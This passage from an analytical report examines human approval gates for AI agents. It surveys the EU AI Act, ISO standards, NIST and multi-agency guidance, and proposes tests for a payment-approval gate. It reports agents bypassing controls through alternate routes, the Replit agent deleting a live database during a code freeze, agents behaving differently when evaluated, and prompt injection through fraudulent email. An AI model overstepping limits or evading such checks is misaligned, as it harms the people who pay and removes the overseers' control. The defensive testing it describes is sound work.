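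The clearest sign of enforcement is a heading on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" in the section on remote biometric identification. The contents page lists no equivalent for other systems, and no heading mentions agents or tool calls.

Requirements about enforcement could also appear in the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies as the place to settle where an agent's privileges are enforced. The paper favours restricting those privileges outside the language model. If the cybersecurity standard required this, it could specify where enforcement happens, which Article 14 leaves open, but it would not necessarily require a person to approve anything.

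The paper was written with access to drafts from January 2026, but confidentiality rules kept it from describing most of the clauses. It predicts that the standards will address agents within their respective scopes. Enrico Panai, who co-wrote it, is also a convenor for the oversight draft, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The paper cites a more pessimistic report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concludes that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The contents page doesn't show which view is right.

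### Controllability in the ISO documents

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers the controllability of automated AI systems. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a system is controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. That other agent can be software, so a system can be controllable without a person in control.

The specification's public scope covers four areas:

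- observing the system's state and moving it from one state to another
- transferring control, and what the transfer costs
- reacting to uncertainty during a transfer
- verifying and validating that control works

Suppose the purchasing agent is halfway through 20 payments when the finance manager decides to take over. The manager needs to observe the system's state, including which payments have gone out, which are waiting and which the bank is still processing. The manager must then be able to switch the agent from running to paused.

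Transferring control takes time. If the agent keeps paying while the manager reads the list, the manager is nominally in charge but does not control those payments. If the agent stops too early, nobody is handling the remaining payments. It may also be unclear whether the manager has accepted control, for example because the connection failed. A good handover procedure would specify who is responsible at each moment and what the agent does if the manager does not respond.

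An approval gate solves a different problem from a transfer of control by letting the manager decide on one payment while the agent remains in control of its other work. Even a perfect transfer of control would not prevent the agent from paying a fraudster beforehand. The full text of TS 8200 is behind a paywall, and its scope does not show whether any clause requires approval of particular actions.

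ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200. It specifically covers control and monitoring by humans, so other software could not serve as the overseer. It applies to organisations of every kind and to the whole life of an AI system, including design and retirement.

The draft of ISO/IEC 42105 went to a 12-week ballot on 24 November 2025. It was in final production in June 2026, but its publication is unconfirmed. The draft's clauses are available only for purchase. Its stated scope includes guidance but doesn't mention requirements, whereas the scope of prEN 18229-3 includes both. A company can follow guidance in many different ways, so buyers should be wary of a claim that an agent "complies with" ISO/IEC 42105.

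### Classification, enforcement and unavoidable approval

The texts can be compared by whether they require the three properties that the purchasing company needs.

| Text | Must the provider sort actions by risk? | Must software block an action until a decision? | Must approval cover every route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, general rules | No, only match oversight to the risk of the whole system | No, though people must be able to intervene or stop the system | No |
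| Article 14, biometric identification | The law itself singles out one kind of decision | The measures must prevent action on unconfirmed matches, by whatever means | Yes, unless a legal exception applies |
| AESIA | No | No, though the provider must supply the means for human validation | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Headings refer to risk scenarios, but the clauses are behind a paywall | A heading refers to technical prevention for biometric systems only | Not clear from the headings |
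| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Not clear from the public scope | Not clear from the public scope | Not clear from the public scope |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | The scope mentions only guidance | The scope mentions only guidance | The scope mentions only guidance |

### Outcomes or individual actions?

Broad wording like Article 14's makes sense because the Act covers products as different as medical devices and recruitment software, and one approval rule would not suit them all. Some automated insulin pumps, for example, adjust insulin delivery every few minutes. A doctor could not approve every change, and waiting for approval could injure the patient.

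Broad wording also lasts longer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that lawmakers chose a technology-neutral definition of AI systems so they wouldn't have to update it whenever designs change. Broad wording also lets a careful provider design better oversight than a crude rule would produce. The provider of the recruitment agent could require human approval for rejections and let the agent read CVs freely, which a rule requiring approval of every action would not allow.

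However, oversight that looks effective for a whole system can still miss its most dangerous action. An assessor could watch a recruiter stop a hiring agent and restore a rejected candidate, and correctly conclude that both functions work. This test would not show whether the agent can reject someone before a recruiter has seen the application. A stop button is also too late once an agent has taken an irreversible action, so agents need oversight requirements for individual actions, at least irreversible ones.

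Such requirements can still specify outcomes. The biometric rule does, and a rule for agents could take the same form: "No action that the provider has classed as irreversible shall take effect, by any route, without a recorded decision by an authorised person." The provider would have to classify the agent's actions, enforce the decision requirement and close any route around it, but could choose its own software and screens. The rule would need an exception for cases where waiting is more dangerous than acting, as with the insulin pump.

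The main weakness is that the provider decides which actions are irreversible, and it could avoid the expense of a gate by listing very few. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An assessor could compare the provider's list with this inventory and question anything that seemed missing.

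A rule about individual actions would also miss harm that shows up only across many actions. If the recruitment agent ranked older candidates slightly lower, a recruiter who approved rejections one at a time might never notice. Someone would have to examine the agent's decisions together, which Article 14's general duty to enable monitoring already supports. Keeping that duty and adding the rule on irreversible actions would be best.

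## What do government and industry frameworks for agents require?

The AI Act and the ISO documents cover all kinds of AI systems, so they leave much about agents unspecified. Cybersecurity agencies and the US standards institute have written guidance specifically for agents. This guidance deals more directly with approval, credentials and shutdown, but it is voluntary.

### The six-agency guide

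The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the most detailed advice. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this means the purchasing company should not let its agent make payments at all. But the guide also explains how to control high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never proposed any. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a low-risk task can include an occasional high-impact action. The company would still have to judge whether purchasing as a whole is low-risk, and the guide gives no threshold for deciding this.

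In one of the guide's invented scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under the agent's identity. An approval gate would stop those payments only if the attacker could not use the agent's credential to release them another way.

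The agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. They do not explain how to combine the three, and a simple method such as ranking actions by expected loss can put a minor error ahead of a serious one. If a $48,000 payment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going to the wrong account, and the agent gets a $100 stationery order wrong half the time, the expected loss is $48 for the payment and $50 for the stationery, so a company using this method would review the stationery first.

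Another recommendation avoids this result by having a person approve every high-impact action beforehand, however unlikely an error is. The agencies' examples of such actions include resetting a system and deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should be quarantined until a person reviews it, which also protects the evidence of what the agent did earlier.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent may still stop and ask for help when it is unsure, and the agencies recommend this as the default, but its confidence should not determine whether the $48,000 payment waits for approval.

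The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a central policy decision point that checks identity and authorisation for each request while the agent runs. They warn against checking permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. Saltzer and Schroeder gave much the same warning in 1975. The agencies also want constraints that agents cannot override and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

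These recommendations come close to complete mediation, but the guide does not specify that an approval must cover the exact amount and account, expire, or work only once. A company could follow the guide and still let one approval release two payments.

The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person's approval for high-stakes ones. A second agent may catch a careless mistake, but a forged email that misleads one agent could mislead another, especially if both use the same model. By Anderson's reasoning, an agent's approval is a poor substitute for a fixed rule.

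The guide says organisations should regularly assess whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including the approval step and other "human-in-the-loop processes". But the agencies set no pass mark, and they admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

### NIST's initiative and the change to "super intelligence"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a wider programme in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it has three parts: helping industry develop standards and helping the United States lead in international standards bodies; supporting open-source protocols; and researching agent security and identity. The initiative is a plan for producing standards, so it does not itself require anyone to approve an agent's actions.

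NIST also asked for public comments on securing agents and planned listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, including in finance. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. If a large customer buys only agents that follow a voluntary standard, sellers have to comply to sell to that customer, even though no law requires it.

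In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project on identifying agents and controlling their access. The project's page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following a September 2026 executive order. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents.

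Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. The official term has no such threshold, so an agent that pays invoices is also an "SI agent". A document's scope is therefore a better guide than its title to which agents it covers. Anyone looking for American guidance now needs to search for both terms, because documents from before September use the old one.

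### What an agent may do and what it tries to do

On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets for agent identity systems in a blog post. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses to the February paper shaped the tenets.

The tenets separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. When the purchasing agent reads an email with a supplier's new account number, the model may propose the change. Other software then decides whether the agent has permission, so the email cannot add to the agent's permissions even if it influences the model. NIST also wants access decisions to be deterministic, so that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer.

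This separation limits the damage from a hijacked agent, but it does not ensure that a person reviews a dangerous action. A deterministic check will still let the fraudulent change through if the rules allow every update to supplier records.

The tenets address this by involving people when the stakes are higher. How strictly an organisation should apply the tenets depends on which tools and data the agent can reach, where it runs and how risky its transactions are. The company would therefore have to decide for itself whether a $48,000 payment or a new account number counts as high stakes. An assessor could check whether the company enforced its own threshold, but would find it harder to object that the threshold was too high.

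Other tenets support the approval gate indirectly. Each agent has an identity separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and it cannot alter the record of its actions. If the agent logged in with the finance manager's account, the payment system could not distinguish payments the manager released from those the agent released on its own.

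Sharing accounts in this way is already common, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an earlier post in the same series. People give agents their personal or company credentials because it is the quickest way to get the agents working. The post describes existing protocols that give an agent its own credentials and a limited share of a user's authority. AuthZen, a newer specification, standardises how software communicates with an outside decision point, which could help the purchasing company apply one payment rule across products from different makers.

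The tenets are a starting point for design and have no conformance tests yet. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. NIST plans demonstrations for enterprises and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten practices on 16 October for incidents in which an agent gets past its controls. The practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but can also apply to companies that deploy agents. The NSA and CISA had already helped write the six-agency guide more than five months earlier, so the National Law Review is wrong to call the practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers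 about reducing the risks of agentic AI.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the scope of the task or ensuring human oversight. These measures may be explicit or implicit. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

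An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads, and actions caused by a backdoor that someone deliberately put in the model.

| What happens | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a second payment tool and uses it to pay $48,000 without the required approval | Yes, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example |
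| The agent tries this, but the payment system rejects the payment | Probably a near-miss |
| The agent changes a supplier's bank details because a fraudulent email told it to | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| The agent pays a fraudster after the manager approves the payment without reading the request | No, because the agent followed its controls |

The Replit agent's deletion of a live database during a code freeze would probably qualify, because the freeze was an explicit policy and nobody told the agent to break it.

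The exclusion makes sense for the practices' main audience. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a system, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. A laboratory needs to know whether its model departed from its task without outside direction, because the remedy may be to change the training, and mixing those cases with attacks would hide any pattern in them.

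The distinction matters less to the purchasing company, however, because it loses the same money and needs to close the same route whether an attacker or the agent started a payment that skipped approval. If the company counted only control incidents, it would overlook the fraudulent email, which is one of the most likely ways for its agent to cause a loss. It may also not know the cause until someone examines the records. The company should therefore log every consequential action that took effect without a valid approval and sort them by cause afterwards.

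A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the same exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He writes that four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, though by his own tally the number is probably over 80. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the practices list the model, the harness, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor, but omit the identities and access tokens through which an agent acts.

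His company sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps, and the higher figure is based on his own count. But the point about identities is sound. The purchasing company's payment system, not the agent, logs which credential released each payment. That log can reveal a missing approval even if the harness has no record of the call.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

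### Tests, shutdown and restart

The incident practices are based on the assumption that an agent will often find and exploit mistakes in its controls. The agencies recommend limiting each agent to the access its task needs and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. They also want mechanisms that can quickly block or end the agent's activity.

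Before using these controls, operators should test them by having people and AI systems try to defeat them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the condition that AI systems should do such testing only where their out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. At the purchasing company, an agent testing the payment gate could get past it and send real money, so the company would need a copy of the payment system with no connection to the bank.

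Under the practices, operators should also test their monitors and assume that the output a monitor reads may contain an attack on it. The practices suggest placing canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when touched, where the agent should never reach. For example, the purchasing company could create a fake supplier record outside the agent's permitted area. Any attempt to open it would show that the agent had more access than the company intended.

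If something goes wrong, software should automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents. Operators should also have policies for shutting agents down when controls fail, or when monitors stop working or show signs of tampering. These policies extend failing closed from a single action to the whole agent. For example, if the purchasing company lost its payment monitor overnight, it would pause the agent rather than leave it unobserved until morning. Participants at a NIST workshop described by MeriTalk warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a good reason to automate the shutdown.

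Investigators should keep records of the actions and tool calls that controls rejected, as well as those that went through. Rejected calls are useful evidence about an approval gate. For example, if an agent tried four routes before finding a fifth that worked, the log will show four refusals.

Before restarting, operators should check that the monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The purchasing company would send the unapproved $48,000 payment through a test copy of the repaired system. A replay can show that the company has closed the route the agent used, but it gives little evidence about routes the agent has not tried.

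Training runs, evaluations and deployments should start or resume only if senior leadership judges the risk acceptable. Leadership makes this decision for a whole run, and one risk assessment can cover several runs, so it does not replace approval of a particular payment.

### The frameworks compared

| | Six-agency guide | NIST tenets | Incident practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | A blog post, with a practice guide to follow | Voluntary, and expressly not legal or compliance guidance |
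| How are actions classified? | By impact, likelihood and reversibility | By the risk of the transaction, the environment, and the data and tools involved | By whether they stay within the agent's intended scope |
| Where does enforcement sit? | At a central policy decision point that checks each request | In access decisions separate from the agent's own choices | In access limits, a network gateway and shutdown mechanisms |
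| What happens without approval? | High-impact actions do not go ahead | People come in when the stakes rise, at a point the organisation chooses | The run does not start or resume without leadership's agreement |
| What testing do they ask for? | Regular assessments of whether the agent can bypass safeguards, including human approval | None yet, though NIST plans demonstrations | Attempts to defeat controls and monitors, and a check of repaired controls before restart |

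Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also guidance, and it too leaves organisations to define their own approval checkpoints. Unlike the six agencies, the 2026 Singapore Consensus also considers an action's sensitivity. This would help with an email containing confidential prices, which deserves review even if its financial impact is modest.

Only the six-agency guide clearly calls for all the main parts of a gate for high-impact actions: a way to classify them, a check on each request and a human decision before the action is taken. It leaves the details to each organisation, so two companies could both claim to follow it while protecting payments very differently.

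Voluntary guidance can still affect a company in court. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect the incident practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If they are right, a company that let its agent make payments without any gate might have to explain why it ignored published advice. However, a court might give less weight to practices written mainly for AI laboratories when the case concerns a purchasing department.

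### Should approval relax as an agent proves reliable?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend "graduated autonomy". An organisation first gives an agent limited access, then evaluates the agent continuously and uses the results to decide when to expand its scope or reduce it after failures. The optional design in Zagarella's internet draft would automate a similar process.

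There is a good practical case for this, because reviewing an agent that is nearly always right wastes time, and staff who see a long series of correct requests may stop reading them. NIST compares the problem to a known attack on login systems, in which criminals send so many authentication prompts that the user eventually accepts one. An agent that asks too often can train people to click "allow" without thinking, and the approval record then suggests more accountability than there was.

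But this is an argument for asking less often whether or not the agent has proved reliable. NIST points to "flight plans", in which a person approves an agent's planned actions in advance. The finance manager might approve a list of 12 invoices, with their amounts and accounts, and let the agent pay them without asking again. If the harness or payment system rejects anything not on the list, the manager makes one careful decision instead of 12 hurried ones.

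Relaxing approval because of a good record is riskier, since a good record is weak evidence that rare errors are absent. Suppose the purchasing agent has proposed 100 payments over the limit and all were correct. An agent that got 3% of such payments wrong would have about a 5% chance of producing that record. At 5 large payments a day, a 3% error rate would mean a wrong payment about once a week. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 correct payments in a row, which would take 600 days.

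Even that calculation assumes that future payments resemble past ones. A new model may behave differently, so the company would have to start counting again after each update. A fraudster who knew that approval became looser after 600 days could also wait until then. The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a good result may not carry over to normal work.

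The record may also be less reliable than it looks. If the company counts a payment as correct because the manager approved it, a manager who approves everything will give the agent a perfect score. The company would need to check independently whether each payment was correct, for instance by confirming it with the supplier.

These objections are much weaker for reversible actions. If the agent edits draft orders well for a month, the company can stop reviewing each edit and check a sample. If an edit turns out to be wrong, staff restore the draft and tighten the rule. The company learns from the error without losing much money, unlike when it has sent $48,000 to a fraudster.

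The six agencies seem to accept this limit. They support increasing autonomy, but they advise that a person should approve high-impact actions, with no exception for agents with a good record. The only change to trust scores they recommend is lowering an agent's trust level when it behaves abnormally. Tightening a rule can safely be automatic, because a mistaken restriction mostly causes delays. Relaxing a rule should require a decision by a named person, who can check whether the evidence covers the action in question.

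The purchasing company could often save as much time by classifying its payments better. A monthly electricity bill may exceed the limit, but a fixed rule could release it without review if the account has not changed for years and the amount is close to last month's. Payments to a new account or for an unusual amount would still wait for the manager, even if the agent had never made a mistake.

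## How can the approval mechanism be tested?

The six-agency guide and the incident practices both call for organisations to try to bypass their own safeguards, but neither lists the tests or the passing results. The purchasing company can derive the tests and passing results from the rule it wants its gate to meet: no payment above the limit shall take effect without a recorded decision by an authorised person.

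The company would run the tests on an offline copy of its payment system. For most of them, it should replace the model with a script that sends preset tool calls. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes a method for specifying and checking business agents, requires approval gates to keep working even if the model follows instructions hidden in text it has read. A script can imitate such a model, and it sends the same calls every time, so a second tester can repeat the result.

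### A test table for the purchasing agent

Every test below uses the $48,000 payment, which should go to account A. Each approval expires after one day. The ledger is the payment system's own list of payments.

| Test | Precondition | Action | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid approval | The manager has approved the payment | The script sends the approved call | One payment of $48,000 to account A | One ledger entry that matches the approval |
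| Reused approval | That payment has gone out | The script sends the same call again | No second payment | Still only one ledger entry |
| Refusal | The manager has refused the payment | The script sends the call again, then tries every other known route | No payment | No ledger entry, and a record of the refusal |
| No reply | The manager and the deputy both have the request | The deadline passes without an answer | No payment, and the request becomes a draft | No ledger entry after the deadline or after the next payment run |
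| Changed parameters | The manager has approved the payment | The tester changes the amount or the account, and the script sends the call | No payment until the manager approves the new version | No ledger entry, and a record of the mismatch |
| Expired approval | The manager approved the payment two days ago | The script sends the approved call | No payment | No ledger entry, and a record of the expiry |
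| Restart | The payment is partly complete | The tester stops the harness and starts it again | No unapproved payment, and no approved payment goes out twice | At most one ledger entry, with an earlier approval |
| Delegation | The purchasing agent has passed the invoice to a payment agent | The payment agent sends the call without approval | No payment | No ledger entry, and a rejection under the payment agent's identity |
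| Missing component | The approval service is offline | The script sends the call | No payment | No ledger entry |
| Loss of the log | The approval log is unavailable | The manager tries to approve, and the script sends the call | No payment until the log works again | No ledger entry, and an alert |

The first test is needed because a gate that blocked every payment would pass all the others. If the company allows emergency overrides, it should also test that an authorised person can use one and that the agent cannot.

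For some rows, the company has to choose the right result before anyone can test for it. When nobody replies, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lets the system notify the person again, proceed with a safe default or abort. A tester could fail a product for doing one of these only if its specification required another. When the log is lost, the company's own rule already determines the right result, because it requires a recorded decision and the software cannot record one.

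To test whether the mechanism detects changed parameters, the tester should separately change the amount, the account number in the call, and the account number in the supplier's record. Podala Narasimha's design ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, so it would not detect the change to the supplier's record.

Stopping the software at random will rarely hit the most dangerous moment in a restart, which comes after the payment system has sent the money and before the harness has recorded the result. When the harness starts again, its own records do not show whether the payment went out. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends stopping the software at five points in a task, from before the work starts to after it is safely complete. For the payment, the tester could stop the harness:

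- before the manager receives the request
- while the request waits
- after approval but before payment
- after payment but before the harness records it
- after the harness records it

To guard against duplicate payments, the harness can save an identifier for the payment before sending it and reuse that identifier when it retries. The payment system can then recognise the repeated request and return the earlier result.

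### Checking the payment system

The evidence column relies mainly on the ledger because a gate can keep an accurate log without stopping anything. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four settings for an automated gate on a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as cancelling reservations. One setting has no gate, and in another the software checks each proposed change, records any failure and makes the change anyway. A stricter setting gives the agent up to two chances to correct a failed change but lets the last version through even if it still fails, whereas the strictest setting blocks it.

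A tester who read only the log might see "check failed" and conclude that the gate had worked, even though the ledger showed that the money had been transferred.

The tester should also check the ledger more than once. Many payment systems send payments in batches, so a payment that is missing from the ledger at noon may still go out overnight.

The same comparison is useful once the agent makes real payments. Each day, the company can match every payment over the limit with one valid approval for the same amount and account. If a payment has no match, either it bypassed approval or a record is faulty. The company should take the list of payments from the bank's statement, since a payment made directly with a bank credential might not appear in the company's own system.

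### What the agent does after a refusal

A script tests only the routes its author thought of, so the company should also run the real agent in the test copy, refuse some of its requests and let it continue.

Logs from runs in which nothing blocked the agent cannot replace this test, because they don't show how it behaves after a refusal. *agent-risk* (2026) demonstrates the problem with 7,200 recorded runs and two gates that let the agent try something else after a block. These gates used scores from an automated monitor, so no person took part. The researchers restarted the agent with each gate in place, using copies of the test environment saved before suspicious steps. Their estimates of how often harm occurred came within 1.5 percentage points of the results of separate live tests.

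They also set a pass mark in advance. In the live tests, one gate met it and the other did not. The failing gate would have passed if every refusal had been treated as the end of the run, because the harm that the agent did after a refusal would not have been counted.

Running the agent from the saved copies also took only 15% of the agent calls that testing both gates live would have needed. However, the pass mark allowed harm in up to a quarter of runs, which may be reasonable for comparing gates in an experiment but would be far too loose for payments.

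### An approval queue that failed its audit

Jarmak's monograph includes an audit of an approval mechanism she built for her own agents, a queue meant to hold decisions the agents were not permitted to make. An agent could prepare an action, but a person had to release it.

Jarmak bases her audit method on four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues. She turns them into questions about the running system:

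- Can the person stop or alter this exact action?
- Can the person inspect the inputs, the target and the consequences before deciding?
- Can the person decide without a forced default or an impossible queue?
- Does the person expect to check for this particular risk, and are they prepared to do so?

The auditor answers the first question by following one action from approval to the lasting change it makes in stored data. For the purchasing company, the auditor follows the $48,000 from the manager's decision, through the harness, to the ledger. The auditor then removes or breaks each component the gate depends on, and also tries rejections, timeouts, outdated approvals and other paths. After each attempt, the auditor checks what changed in the stored data. All of this should happen in a contained environment.

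The queue failed for two reasons. Some scripts failed open, meaning they let actions through when a required component was missing. The software also built commands without the validation that the gate should have enforced, which weakened the link between the proposal a person reviewed and the command that ran. The system could report that an approval existed even when an action bypassed the person.

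Another of Jarmak's controls had a similar defect. It was supposed to block an agent from changing code until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped enforcing this rule when a program it needed was missing.

This is a single case, told by the person who built the system. She labels it as narrative only and gives no figures for how many actions got past the queue, so it can't show how common such failures are. It is still a good reason to include the missing-component test, which takes little effort to run. A tester who tried the queue only while every component was working would have missed the first defect.

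### A robot's approval gate, with and without the gate

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested an approval gate in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. The agent requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space shared with people, sometimes with approval and sometimes without. The gate blocked 100% of the high-risk requests that lacked approval, and all of them went ahead when the researchers removed the gate.

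Qin and colleagues report using five random seeds for the gate experiment but don't report the number of requests. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of trials. The main experiments are described as using 1,000 trials for each combination of method and task, with 200 for each of five seeds, but another passage gives 1,000 trials per seed for the full set of experiments.

Both results follow almost directly from the design. The gate was designed to block high-risk requests that lacked approval, and nothing else in the simulation checked for approval. A perfect score mainly shows that the programmers implemented the rule correctly.

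The comparison is still a useful model for the purchasing company, which should run its own tests once with the gate switched off. If the unapproved $48,000 payment doesn't go out even then, something else must have stopped it, such as an empty test account, and the test would have passed whether or not the gate worked.

The experiment provides no evidence about human judgement, because software generated the approvals at random, regardless of whether an action was safe. A real manager might notice a suspicious account number, or might approve the request after reading 40 similar ones. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave human decisions to a future user study.

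The paper also shows that a gate can check every request and still allow the wrong ones. In 1,000 trials, the agent attempted 507 unauthorised actions, and the software blocked 490. The other 17 passed its checks, which the researchers attribute to rules that depended on the robot's surroundings. At the purchasing company, the equivalent would be a payment that the software checks but wrongly classes as below the limit, perhaps because it misreads the currency. The tests should therefore include amounts just above and below the limit, in every currency the company uses.

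### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the script makes 300 attempts to pay without a valid approval and the gate stops them all. If the gate fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The tester can find the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of clean trials, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

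This bound applies only to the kinds of attempt the tester sampled. If all 300 trials went through the main payment tool, they provide no evidence about a second tool, which may have no gate. Dividing the trials equally among six routes would leave 50 for each, and 50 trials without a failure would show only that a route's failure rate is below about 6%.

The attempts must also be independent. If the software always treats the same call the same way, sending that call 300 times amounts to one test. The tester should vary the amount, the account, the timing and the steps before the payment.

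This evidence is much easier to collect for a gate than for an agent's reliability, because the tester does not have to wait for real payments. A script making one attempt a second could finish 30,000 in under nine hours. If none succeeded, the gate's failure rate for attempts of that kind would be below about 1 in 10,000. But a low average across the tester's attempts offers limited protection against an attacker, who would look for the one case that fails and use it repeatedly.

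A single failure is simpler to interpret. If one unapproved payment over the limit takes effect, the product has broken the rule, and testers don't need to estimate a failure rate to show it.

### Finding routes and breaking components

More trials cannot reveal an untested route, so the company needs a route inventory that lists every way a payment can take effect. Like the gate, the inventory should start from the effect rather than the type of tool. An inventory of "email tools", for example, would miss calendar invitations, which also send meeting details outside the organisation, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* points out.

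*Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends diagramming how data flows between callers, agents, tools and data stores to decide where to put controls. The company can compare this diagram with the payment system's list of credentials that can release money. If a credential is on the list but not in the diagram, the diagram is probably missing a route. An inventory can still be incomplete, and it goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool.

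To learn what happens when something breaks, the company needs not only a complete inventory but also fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause failures such as a crash, a lost connection or a full disk. Fault injection would have exposed Jarmak's missing-component problem. Qin and colleagues say that the system in their robot experiment blocks all actions if the governance software fails, but they do not report a test in which that software crashed. The faults they describe injecting concern the robot's work, such as too much force or a person coming close.

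Fault injection covers only the failures that testers think of. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program has a property for every input and sequence of steps the proof's assumptions allow. For a small gate with fixed rules, it could prove that the program never releases a payment over the limit without a matching, unexpired approval. It is less practical for a large payment system and impractical for the language model.

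Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their checks, but they assume that the robot accepts commands only from the governance software. The purchasing company would need to establish the same about its payment system before relying on such a proof. Qin and colleagues also report no bypass in 240,000 logged decisions. However, those logs came from the governance software, so a command that reached the robot another way might not have appeared in them. An independent record of the robot's movements would have been better evidence.

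The company should make the inventory first, because it shows where to inject faults and whether a proof's assumptions hold. It should then inject faults on every route that can move money. A formal proof would be worth its cost if many companies used the same gate, since the supplier could prove the core program correct once. Each customer would still have to check its own credentials and connections.

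### What ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 contributes

Testers also have to plan and prioritize these tests and keep usable records. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, covers this work. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI systems. Testers who claim conformance must follow the test processes in that series and document their tests as it requires.

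Under the ISO specification, testers identify what could go wrong, judge how severe and likely it is, and choose tests for the risks that testing can reduce. The purchasing company would begin with the risk that a large payment takes effect without approval. Integration testing, which checks whether components work together, suits this risk because the harness and the payment system might each work correctly while the connection between them fails. The restart test fits under disaster and recovery testing, which the specification also lists.

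The specification mentions oversight of decisions as an area to examine for risks, but none of its headings concerns approval gates. It also allows a company to deal with a risk without testing, for example by accepting it. A company could therefore follow the required process without ever checking whether a refused payment can go out through another tool, if its risk assessment missed or accepted that risk. The specification would provide a recognised way to plan and document the specific checks in the test table.

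ISO defines verification as confirming that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use. Passing the tests in the table verifies the gate, but validating it for the purchasing department would also require evidence that the manager can recognise a bad payment in the time available.

A pass applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. ISO suggests continuous testing for AI systems whose behaviour can change during use, but it can become possible to bypass an approval gate even if the model stays the same. Whenever permissions, execution paths or recovery procedures change, Jarmak recommends rechecking who can actually stop an action. The purchasing company should also rerun its tests before it gives the agent a new tool or credential.

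## How can the people who approve be tested?

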